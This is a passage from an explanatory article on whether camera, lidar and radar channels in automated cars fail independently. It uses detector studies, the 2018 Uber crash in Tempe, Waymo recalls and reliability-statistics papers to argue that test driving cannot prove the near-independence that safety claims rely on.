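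Varying the inputs thus made the errors differ more than varying the networks did, which is encouraging for diverse sensors. But the inputs were five views of a digit rather than data from a camera, a lidar and a radar, and reading digits is much simpler than finding pedestrians. The networks were also wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of their inputs, far more often than would be acceptable for any channel in a driverless car. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they do not directly apply to physically different sensors.

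### Camera and lidar on the same objects

In a more recent study, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of real urban driving data. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one, or neither. They aimed to improve sensor fusion, so they did not report a test of independence, but the percentages they reported are enough to calculate the error correlation.

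| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

At every distance, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. Both detectors do worse on distant objects, which explains part of the overall correlation of 0.40. The correlation within each distance band must have other causes. The correlation also varies by type of object, from 0.31 for pedestrians and bicycles to 0.51 for trucks.

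The sensors complement each other. The lidar detector found 22.4% of all objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector found 8.6% that the lidar detector missed. The camera helped most with small objects. It alone found 16.8% of the traffic cones, but only 2.9% of the trucks. Littlewood and Miller's idea that different inputs are hard for different methods is therefore partly right for these sensors, but the inputs that are hard for both have a larger effect.

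The miss rates are high partly because the labels include distant and partly hidden objects, and because a detection counts only if its outline, seen from above, overlaps the true one sufficiently. A detector that places a pedestrian slightly too far away can therefore be counted as missing them, even though a car might still brake in time. Most of these misses would not be dangerous, and the dangerous ones might be either more or less correlated than the rest. Cao and colleagues also stress that the results depend on which pair of detectors is compared. The comparison does not include radar, the sensor Mobileye relies on to differ most from the camera.

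*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes another measure of shared errors, the "coverage of error", defined as one minus the average share of results in an image that all the detectors get wrong. The camera and lidar detectors would score 68.8% on misses if the measure were calculated over all objects instead of image by image. The score is useful for judging how much a combined system could detect at best, but it does not measure dependence, because two accurate detectors that always fail together would score higher than two poor ones that fail independently.

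The camera and lidar results support the finding by Gottschalk and his co-authors, who studied digits, that different inputs lower the correlation but leave it far above 0.01, which is already enough to undo most of the saving in test driving. These results don't determine the correlation for a channel that fails once in thousands of hours. The closest evidence on rare failures comes from the students' programs, which failed on fewer than one input in a thousand on average. An average pair of programs shared only about 2% of its failures, far less than the two detectors did, yet joint failures were 36 times as frequent as independence predicts. The camera and lidar detectors miss far more often, and their joint misses were only 1.5 times as frequent as independence predicts.

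## What makes cameras, radar and lidar fail at the same time?

A camera, a radar and a lidar on the same car observe the same road, share some of the car's hardware, rely on models trained on overlapping data and send their detections to the same software. Any of these can cause the sensors to fail together. Combining sensors that work on different physical principles mainly protects against shared failures caused by the scene, such as by weather, and pairing a camera with a radar protects against these much better than pairing it with a lidar.

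### Fog, rain and snow

K-Radar is a public dataset of about 35,000 radar frames, with matching camera images and lidar data, covering seven kinds of weather. *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors tested on K-Radar, including the group's new detector and its earlier radar detector, *RADE-Net* (2026). The scores below are the *average precision* for detecting cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

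| Sensors | Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | CasA | 82.2 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 49.9 | 36.9 |
| Lidar and camera | MixedFusion | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Radar | RADE-Net | 66.3 | 82.1 | 57.2 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Radar and camera | DinoRADE | 72.8 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |

The lidar detector loses almost half its score in fog and more than half in heavy snow. The lidar-and-camera detector still loses almost half its score in heavy snow. Both sensors depend on light, and water droplets and snowflakes scatter a lidar's near-infrared light much as they scatter visible light. Automotive radar waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they mostly pass through fog.

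The frames for each kind of weather come from different roads, so part of the difference may come from the traffic. For example, both radar detectors score higher in fog than in normal weather. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute such results to differences in the number and distance of labelled objects in each kind of weather.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that lidar detectors scored higher the more heavily it snowed in recordings from Michigan and Canada. Deleting the falling snowflakes from the Michigan data raised scores by an average of 6.7%, so the falling snow did harm detection. But cars in the heaviest snow returned more laser points, perhaps because the snow lying on them made them larger and less shiny, and the benefit of these extra points outweighed the harm. A developer who sorted test results by snowfall alone would wrongly conclude that snow doesn't harm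 these detectors.

In K-Radar, the radar detectors provide a partial check on whether the heavy-snow frames were harder for reasons other than the snow. If they were, the radar scores should fall sharply too, but they don't. Most of the lidar's loss is therefore probably due to the snow.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the choice of second sensor matters. Suppose it is foggy for 1% of driving time, and that in fog a camera channel misses 50 times as many hazards as in clear air, a lidar channel 20 times as many and a radar channel 1.5 times as many. Even if the channels fail independently within the fog and outside it, the camera and lidar miss the same hazard about six times as often as they would if they failed independently over all driving, and nine in ten of their joint misses happen in fog. For the camera and radar, the dependence factor c is only about 1.2.

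Mobileye's argument from physics is therefore sound for weather if the second channel is radar. But in a two-out-of-three vote, if fog makes the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian, those two sensors outvote the radar that detected the person.

The radar may not detect the person either. Across all weather conditions, RADE-Net scores 56.8 for cars but 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles when trained on several kinds of road user. Pedestrians and bicycles reflect little radar energy, and K-Radar contains few examples of them.

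### When the camera sees nothing

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, come close to testing Mobileye's original pair, a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel. They sorted K-Radar's 58 recorded sequences by camera visibility. In nine, snow, rain or fog obscured the whole image. They then scored two detectors that use only lidar and radar on how well they located cars in a bird's-eye view.

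| Camera's view | First lidar-and-radar detector (L4DR) | Second (3D-LRF) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 68.8 |
| Partly blocked | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| Fully blocked | 59.0 | 38.8 |

When the camera was blind, both detectors fell short of a perfect score by nearly twice as much as when its view was clear. If their misses follow the same pattern, the second channel is about twice as likely to miss an object when the car depends on it entirely. This evidence is rough because the sequences come from different roads, which probably also explains the slightly higher scores with a partly blocked camera.

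Merging a blocked camera's data with lidar and radar data made detection worse. When Park and colleagues added a camera to a detector that used lidar and radar, and trained all its parts together, its score fell from 38.8 to 25.4 in the sequences where the camera was fully blocked. A separate camera channel would have missed the cars, but it would not have interfered with detection by lidar and radar.

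### Does fog cause misses in one sensor and ghosts in the other?

Mobileye defended pairing cameras with lidars by arguing that fog makes cameras miss objects but makes lidars report objects that aren't there. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured what a lidar receives in fog. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in a car park and used a fog machine to put a bank of fog in between. The droplets reflect part of each laser pulse straight back to the sensor and weaken the part that travels to the vehicle and back.

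A typical lidar reports only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. In the densest fog, where vehicles' echoes had less than 40% of their normal strength, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the pulses aimed at a vehicle, and among the two strongest for 25.5%. The fog's echo can therefore appear as a false object and displace the real one from the lidar's report of the same pulse.

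A vehicle at 15 metres returns so many laser points that a detector might still find it with only a third of them. But the pedestrian in the dark coat, 60 metres away, returned only five points in clear air, and a third of those would be one or two.

If the lidar channel reports the fog bank as an obstacle, the car brakes anyway, and Mobileye's defence works. But developers don't want cars that brake for fog, and many published methods delete the points that fog creates. If the software deletes those points when the echo from a real obstacle has already been lost, the lidar channel reports an empty road, as the camera does.

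Fog can make a camera system report objects that aren't there, as well as miss real ones. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) tested language models that describe the road from either camera images or radar data. It rated the descriptions by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and invented objects. In fog, the camera model scored 0.04 and invented objects at a rate above 90%, while the radar models stayed above 0.44. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a car, because the models weren't trained on the fog recordings and a model that writes descriptions is more prone to inventing objects than an ordinary detector. They still undermine the assumption that a camera system in fog reports nothing.

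Fog can make both cameras and lidar miss real objects and detect "ghosts", objects that aren't there. A developer who wants to treat camera misses and lidar ghosts as separate problems has to measure how often the lidar misses objects when the camera does.

### Hidden, brief and unusual hazards

A parked van hides a child from nearly every sensor on the car at once. The van blocks the light that cameras and lidar rely on, and radar only occasionally picks up an echo that has bounced underneath it. Using sensors that work on different physical principles therefore helps little, though a sensor on the front corner of the car may detect the child sooner than one on the roof.

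Mobileye's RSS rules address hidden hazards by changing how the car drives. The fourth of the five rules Weast lists is to be cautious where visibility is limited. The car assumes, for instance, that a pedestrian may step out from behind a lorry at up to some maximum speed. This works only if the software correctly identifies which areas are hidden. A channel that interprets a blocked view as an empty road will not slow the car.

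How long a cause lasts affects what a developer can do about it. Berk and colleagues distinguish weather, which lasts minutes to hours and changes a sensor's overall error rate, from rain gusts, low sun and poorly reflecting objects, whose effects often last only seconds. These brief causes produce errors in several consecutive measurements. Spray from a lorry on a wet road acts similarly, affecting light like a short patch of fog. A developer can prevent the car from driving itself in heavy fog, but three seconds of spray is too short for a handover to a human driver.

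Debouncing (waiting for a detection to persist) removes most random errors, because they rarely repeat, but leaves the runs of errors that spray or low sun causes. The remaining errors therefore tend to have a physical cause, which may also affect another sensor. Debouncing can thus lower each channel's failure rate while raising the correlation between the channels' failures.

Unusual objects can also be hard for several sensors to detect. A chain across a driveway covers few camera pixels, returns few laser points and may give only a weak radar echo. Researchers have built objects that both a camera detector and a lidar detector missed, so sensors that rely on different physics can miss the same object. This doesn't show that they often do so with ordinary objects.

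### Power, clocks, brackets and dirt

Channels that appear separate in a block diagram often share hardware. In *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues describe a research platform with a camera, a radar and three range cameras that stand in for lidars. A single aluminium frame holds the equipment. A common signal from a microcontroller triggers the sensors simultaneously, one small computer processes their data, and a battery powers the platform on the move. These are sensible choices for a prototype, and a production car would duplicate some of the parts, but each makes the sensors depend on a shared component.

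A dead battery or a crashed computer stops every sensor at once, which is dangerous but easy to notice. The platform treats a sensor as impaired if its data stop arriving for a set time. Faults that leave the data flowing are harder to detect. Suppose a shared clock stamps every measurement a tenth of a second late. A vehicle approaching at a relative speed of 30 metres per second is then three metres closer than every channel reports. The channels agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

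Sensors on a shared bracket can also fail together. If the bracket twists by half a degree, an object 60 metres ahead seems to move about half a metre to one side in every sensor's data. If only one sensor twists, its data disagree with the others' and a check can detect the error, unless engineers later calibrate the other sensors against the twisted one. Even small misalignments matter when software merges sensor data. Park and colleagues improved their detectors' scores by up to two points by letting the software search nearby pixels for the best match to a lidar or radar measurement.

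Health checks can also make sensors depend on each other. Stelzer and colleagues use data from the camera and a light sensor to set the distance up to which the range sensors can be trusted in bright sunlight. The fusion software then ignores range data from beyond that distance. If faulty camera data make the distance too short, the car can lose good range data as well as good images.

On a salted winter road, dirty spray can cover every sensor at the front of the car within the same few kilometres, whereas the mud on the front camera in Weast's example affects only one channel. If one tank and one pump supply all the cleaning nozzles, a frozen pipe leaves all the sensors dirty. Engineers can find many of these shared parts by working through the design (*What can design analysis and safety standards establish?*).

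### Labels and missing examples

Perception networks learn from labels, and developers often use one sensor to label another's data. Lidar is well suited to labeling radar frames, which are hard for a person to read, and to supplying distances for camera images. K-Radar filled in missing labels with an automated process that used lidar and camera data.

Training a radar network on labels made from lidar and camera data can remove radar's physical advantage over those sensors. Suppose heavy snow hides a car from the lidar and the camera but not from the radar. The car then gets no label, so if the network detects it during training, it is penalised as if for a false detection. After enough such examples, the network learns to ignore cars that the other sensors can't detect.

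Leitgeb and colleagues found this kind of penalty in the K-Radar dataset. Their detector correctly identified vehicles that had no label, especially parked and oncoming ones, and training counted these detections as errors. They didn't trace the missing labels to a particular sensor, so it isn't clear how many result from lidar or camera misses.

Tests often use the same labels as ground truth. If the lidar and camera both miss a car and the labels come from their data, the test doesn't record a miss for either, and the measured correlation is too low. Ikeda and colleagues avoided this by recording each scene before they added the fog. About 100 clear frames gave them the position of every surface, including those the fog later hid. This method works for parked cars but not for moving traffic.

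Labelling rules are another shared cause of failure. They determine whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and whether a chain counts as an obstacle. If the rules leave out chains, labellers will skip them in both camera images and lidar data, and the networks trained on each will learn to treat chains as background.

The training data for different sensors can also lack the same examples. In K-Radar's training data, pedestrians make up 24% of the labelled objects in fog, 1.6% in normal weather and none in rain. Detection scores for pedestrians follow a similar pattern.

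| Detector | Sensors | Pedestrians in fog | In normal weather | In rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoRADE | Radar and camera | 51.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Physics can't explain why a pedestrian would be so much easier to detect in fog than in clear air. Leitgeb and colleagues cite both the number of examples and the simple scenes in the fog recordings. DinoRADE and RADE-Net are not independent designs, because DinoRADE processes its radar data with a modified version of RADE-Net. Still, adding a camera greatly raised the score in fog, where the training data contained many pedestrians, but not in rain, where it contained none.

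A developer can reduce this problem by collecting separate training data for each channel. But if both collections come from ordinary driving, both will contain thousands of parked cars and perhaps no one in a wheelchair in the middle of the road, because every fleet rarely encounters such cases.

### The map and the car's position

A car usually needs to know where the road runs before it can decide whether an object matters. If all channels use the same map and the same estimate of the car's position, a sideways error of one metre in either can make every channel place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are at the edge of the lane.

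The sensors that detect objects may also be used to map the route and locate the car. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 used lidar data to detect objects, build the map of its route and check its position along it. A lidar fault in such a car could distort the position estimate, which the camera and radar results also depend on.

### The death in Tempe

Software that processes detections can make several working sensors ineffective, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failures during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

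| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
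| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't detect that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could have used her movement to predict that she was crossing only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

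The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as new, with no history or known velocity. The software gave some sensors priority over others and favoured recent detections, so the lidar's detection seems to have displaced the radar's more useful one, though the NTSB doesn't describe it that way.

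The sensors detected the obstacle early enough for the car to stop. Uber's software treated braking as an emergency only if the deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared or had to increase faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction within three and a half seconds of the radar's detection would therefore have left enough time to stop.

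Once the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The company relied on the human operator to react to real emergencies, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians could not help either, because it was designed to switch off whenever Uber's system was being tested.

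Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is consistent with the record, which shows that the radar had detected Herzberg by then.

The radar and the lidar would both have passed a test that counts only misses. Multiplying their miss probabilities would not account for this crash, because both sensors sent their detections to the same tracker, which relied on one set of assumptions about where people cross the road. Separate trackers might have helped, but not if both teams had written them from the same requirements.

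### Waymo's chains, gates and poles

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, injuring nobody. In a report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the objects or how it responded to them. The report doesn't separate the two causes or name a sensor.

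Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It fixed them with a software update and did not change the sensors. This suggests that the sensors had recorded enough data about the barriers for better software to avoid them, at least in most cases. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely but does not claim that it ruled them out.

InsideEVs reports that Waymo issued a recall in June 2024 over problems identifying "a pole or pole-like permanent object". Unlike thin barriers, which are difficult targets, a utility pole should be easy to detect because it is solid, upright and stationary, and gives a lidar a clear echo. An earlier recall that year, of 444 vehicles, concerned vehicles under tow, which are large and easy to detect but don't move in the direction they face. In both cases it is more likely that the software misinterpreted the object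 than that every sensor missed it.

Two recall reports that Waymo filed in 2026 show why it matters at which stage a failure starts. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* that its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Perception had worked, so another sensor would have made no difference. In July, it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It said the software might either fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first would be a perception failure, and even that could come from the sensors, the software that combines them, the training data or the map.

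## Can independence itself be proved by driving?

A list of shared causes doesn't show how often they make two particular channels fail together. To find out, a developer could fit both channels to the same cars, drive them on ordinary roads and count the joint failures. This can show that joint failures are fairly rare. But showing that they are as rare as the multiplication argument requires would take about as much driving as testing the whole system directly.

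### Counting shared failures

Suppose channel A fails once in 10,000 hours, as in Weast's example, and the car is allowed at most one joint failure in 100 million hours. Channel A fails 10,000 times in that period, so channel B may fail on at most one of those occasions.

By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that B shares no more than one in 10,000 of A's failures takes about 30,000 failures of A, none of them shared by B. If A fails once every 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures takes 300 million hours of driving. Testing the whole car against a limit of one failure in 100 million hours takes just as long, or nine billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

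The two figures match whatever numbers the developer starts with. If A fails λ times an hour and the car may fail at most T times an hour, B may share at most a fraction T/λ of A's failures. The rule then requires 3λ/T failures of A, and collecting them takes

(3λ/T) ÷ λ = 3/T hours.

The failure rate of channel A cancels out. If A is less reliable, the tester has more failures to examine, but B may then fail in a smaller fraction of those cases. A joint failure is also a failure of the car, so both tests count the same event.

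Smaller tests support weaker claims, in the same proportion:

| Failures of A, none shared by B | Driving needed | Share of A's failures that B may still share | Joint failures at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours |
| 300 | 3 million hours | 1 in 100 | 1 million hours |
| 3,000 | 30 million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours |
| 30,000 | 300 million hours | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million hours |

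A large company could therefore show that the error correlation is no higher than about 0.01. A fleet that drove Waymo's 271 million miles, or about nine million hours at 30 miles per hour, would record about 900 failures of such a channel. If B shared none of them, the car would have at most one joint failure in three million hours. But in every row, the cars drive three times as long as the interval between joint failures that they demonstrate. Testing the whole car without considering the channels would take just as long.

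Even perfectly independent channels could fail this test. If they fail together by chance once per 100 million hours, they will average three joint failures in 300 million hours and have only a 5% chance of none.

The developer also has to detect the joint failures. When two channels both miss a pedestrian, they both report a clear road, so finding these cases requires separate ground truth for all the driving. A new software version could change which failures the channels share.

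### How much data would prove a low correlation?

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking how precisely a tester can measure the correlation. If the system is allowed to fail with probability P per kilometre, two independent networks can each be allowed to fail with probability √P, but the correlation ρ can be at most about √P if most of the saving is to remain. In their low case, P is one in five billion, so ρ can be at most about 0.000014.

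Even if the true correlation is zero, the correlation in a sample, r, will differ from zero by chance. To estimate by how much, Gottschalk and colleagues use a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Because a correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, sample correlations near those limits have a lopsided distribution. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that z approximately follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3) for N observations. Near zero, z and r are almost equal, so the standard deviation of r is about 1/√N. To show that ρ is below √P, the tester needs enough observations to make the margin of error no larger than √P:

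k/√N ≤ √P, which gives N ≥ k²/P

Here k is the number of standard deviations that the chosen confidence level requires. Halving the limit on ρ quadruples the data needed, so the square root disappears and the tester again needs a number of observations proportional to 1/P.

Gottschalk and colleagues give values of k² from 2.7 at 95% confidence to 13.8 at 99.99%. These values are for a one-sided limit, but their formula describes a two-sided interval, for which k² would be 3.8 and 15.1. Both ranges are close to the 3.0 and 9.2 of the zero-failure rule. In the low case, testing the system directly takes 15 billion kilometres, and proving a low correlation takes 13.5 billion, or 1.35 trillion frames at one labelled frame every ten metres. If the developer already knew that the networks were independent, 52 million frames would be enough.

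The normal approximation is doubtful here. Fisher derived it for pairs of normally distributed measurements, but each observation here records only whether a failure occurred, and failures are rare. Over 13.5 billion kilometres, two independent networks that just met their limits would fail together only 2.7 times on average. One more joint failure would raise the measured correlation by more than a third of its permitted maximum, so the estimate moves in steps too large for a normal distribution to fit closely.

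Counting joint failures directly avoids the approximation. Since joint failures double when ρ equals √P, the tester has to distinguish a rate of P from a rate of 2P. The zero-failure rule requires 1.5/P kilometres for this, but independent networks would have only a 22% chance of passing. To give them an 80% chance, the tester could allow up to 12 joint failures over about 10/P kilometres. The multiple of 1/P depends on the test design, but the scale is the same as in Fisher's method. In Weast's example, the test that allows 12 failures would take about a billion hours.

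### Two papers on ultra-reliable software

In 1993, two papers made a more general version of this argument about software for aircraft and other systems whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once every ten billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

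Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether a majority vote among three separately written programs would avoid the problem. In their example, each program runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the programs fail independently, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, they put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about 1%. (The true maximum is about half that, because at least two programs have to fail.)

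The exact formula shows what the tester would have to measure:

P(vote fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail)

The vote fails whenever two programs fail together, so each pair has to meet the target for the whole system. Independence would let the tester calculate the probability that a pair fails together from the much larger failure probabilities of single programs. Without independence, the tester has to measure that probability directly, which takes as long as testing the vote.

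Systems can run for a long time without failing together even when their failures aren't independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. A tester who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would underestimate the rate of joint failures more than 300-fold. Each program would fail only about nine times during the test, which is too few to rule out that the programs share a quarter of their failures, even if none of the nine were shared.

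Experiments can disprove independence but can't establish it for very reliable systems. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their students' programs failed together often enough for them to count the joint failures. Butler and Finelli write that for ultra-reliable software, "negative results are possible, but never positive results."

Their argument assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant and that the tests resemble real use. They point out that a changing probability would only make testing harder. They also assume that the tester has no reliable way to predict joint failures from something easier to measure. They argue that any such method would itself need testing on many sets of programs, each for more than 100,000 years, but they don't prove that one is impossible. They accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers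 with separate housings and power supplies, though not one that a test could prove.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what a tester may believe after a test without failures. They also assume a constant failure rate and realistic tests. If the tester begins with no information about the rate, the probability that the system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

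t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system thus has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 30,000 hours without a joint failure, a two-channel car would have only a 0.03% chance of going another 100 million hours without one.

A tester who begins with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim more, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to claim an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand, so the tester essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

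Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. They noted that measuring the dependence between channels in operation raises the original testing problem again. A developer could instead point to earlier projects whose channels turned out to be nearly independent. With ten successes in ten projects and no other information, the formula from BMW's pedestrian example would still give the next project a one-in-twelve chance of failure. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has confirmed each success, which would itself take an enormous amount of driving if joint failures are very rare.

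Complete ignorance is an extreme starting point, since a developer knows, for example, whether two channels share a power supply. But Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long test without failures improved the result only modestly, when an improvement of several orders of magnitude was needed.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but the tester then had to trust the simulation and the software that checks each answer. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

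### Which assumptions can shorten the test?

These results apply to a developer who relies on representative driving and assumes nothing about why the channels fail. Additional assumptions can shorten the test considerably, but the developer has to defend them.

A tester can stage hazards instead of waiting for them (*Which tests look for shared failures directly?*). In BMW's example of a partly blocked lane, it takes six million encounters to show with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most one in two million. That many encounters would take 300 million hours of ordinary driving, but only 100,000 hours if each were staged and took one minute. Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility for systems that rarely receive an input and are quick to test, but not for flight computers, which process inputs many times a second.

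The staged encounters have to be as difficult as real ones and occur in realistic proportions. Werling and colleagues treat the driving scenario as a common cause, because some scenarios are difficult for several sensors at once. They therefore estimate sensor performance separately for each scenario and recommend track tests for rare, dangerous ones. This accounts for dependence caused by known differences between scenarios, but not for dependence that remains within each scenario or for scenarios nobody has thought of.

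Measuring less serious errors is another shortcut, because they are more frequent. Berk and colleagues point out that the rate of errors lasting one measurement cycle is easier to measure than the rate of errors lasting several. If brief joint errors were 1,000 times as common as dangerous ones, a tester could measure their rate with about a thousandth of the driving. But the tester would also need to know what fraction of joint errors last long enough to be dangerous, and measuring that directly would require as much driving as before. Estimating it from one channel's errors assumes that shared errors last no longer than others, which is doubtful because shared causes such as spray tend to produce the longer-lasting errors.

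Knowledge of the design can also help (*What can design analysis and safety standards establish?*). In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) describe engineers seeking approval for a two-channel protection system. The engineers multiplied the channels' failure probabilities, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, hoping that these cautious figures left enough room for some dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo instead put a number on the assessor's doubt that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would.

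In their example, each channel is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and the assessor has a 10% doubt that the channels fail independently. Independence would give a joint failure probability of 1 in a million. Before any testing, the cautious estimate is about 1 in 10,000, because there is a 10% chance that the channels are not independent, in which case they might always fail together. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the estimate falls to about 1 in 48,000. By their formula, about 39,000 such demands would reduce it to 1 in 500,000. This is much less testing than a direct proof would take, but the estimate is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, not a 95% confidence limit.

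The result depends heavily on the initial doubt. If the doubt were 50% instead of 10%, the estimate after 2,000 demands would be about 1 in 7,000. The assessor has to justify the 10% from the design, because no practical amount of driving could justify it.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, recommends recording which channel failed, not only whether the whole system did. Many failures of one channel with none shared would suggest low dependence, while a few shared failures and no separate ones would suggest high dependence. Popov reports that this extra detail can make an assessor confident in the system either sooner or later than the system's record alone would. The detail affects confidence through the assessor's initial beliefs about how the channels' failure probabilities are related. Without such beliefs, the assessor can use only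 the count of joint failures.

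## Which tests look for shared failures directly?

Test driving can quickly show that two channels are strongly dependent, though it can't show that they are almost independent. If a camera channel and a radar channel shared a third of their failures, a few dozen failures would be enough to reveal it. A tester can count joint failures in labelled recordings, infer them from how sensors agree and disagree, provoke them, or extrapolate to them from smaller errors.

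### Counting joint failures in labelled recordings

The simplest test runs both channels on the same recordings and compares their output with reference truth. Every real object then falls into one of four cells. The percentages that Cao and colleagues report for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes give this table:

| | Lidar finds the object | Lidar misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the object | 37.8% | 8.6% |
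| Camera misses it | 22.4% | 31.2% |

The *conditional failure rate* is the share of one channel's failures in which the other also fails. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those the camera detector found. If the detectors failed independently, these percentages would be the same.

Testing each channel separately can't fill in this table. Given only the two detectors' miss rates, the share of objects that both missed could be anything from zero to 40%. Most published analyses of detector failures give only such totals. Cao and colleagues describe these analyses as reporting how performance varies with distance, weather or the type of object.

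The *chi-squared test* checks whether chance could explain the pattern. If the channels are independent, the expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of objects, N. The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the four cells. Under independence, it exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of samples. For a two-by-two table, it equals Nρ², where ρ is the correlation. With 187,544 objects and a correlation of 0.40, the statistic is about 30,000.

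This statistic overstates the evidence, because the same parked car can appear in many frames and the test counts each appearance as a new observation. If every object appeared 20 times, counting each one once would still give a statistic of about 1,500. With a weaker correlation, though, repeated frames could determine the result, so a tester should count each object once.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the test to their pairs of neural networks, and it rejected independence every time, even for the most uncertain eighth of the letters, where a penalty during training had cut the correlation to 0.07. With about 8,200 letters in that group, the test statistic would be around 40.

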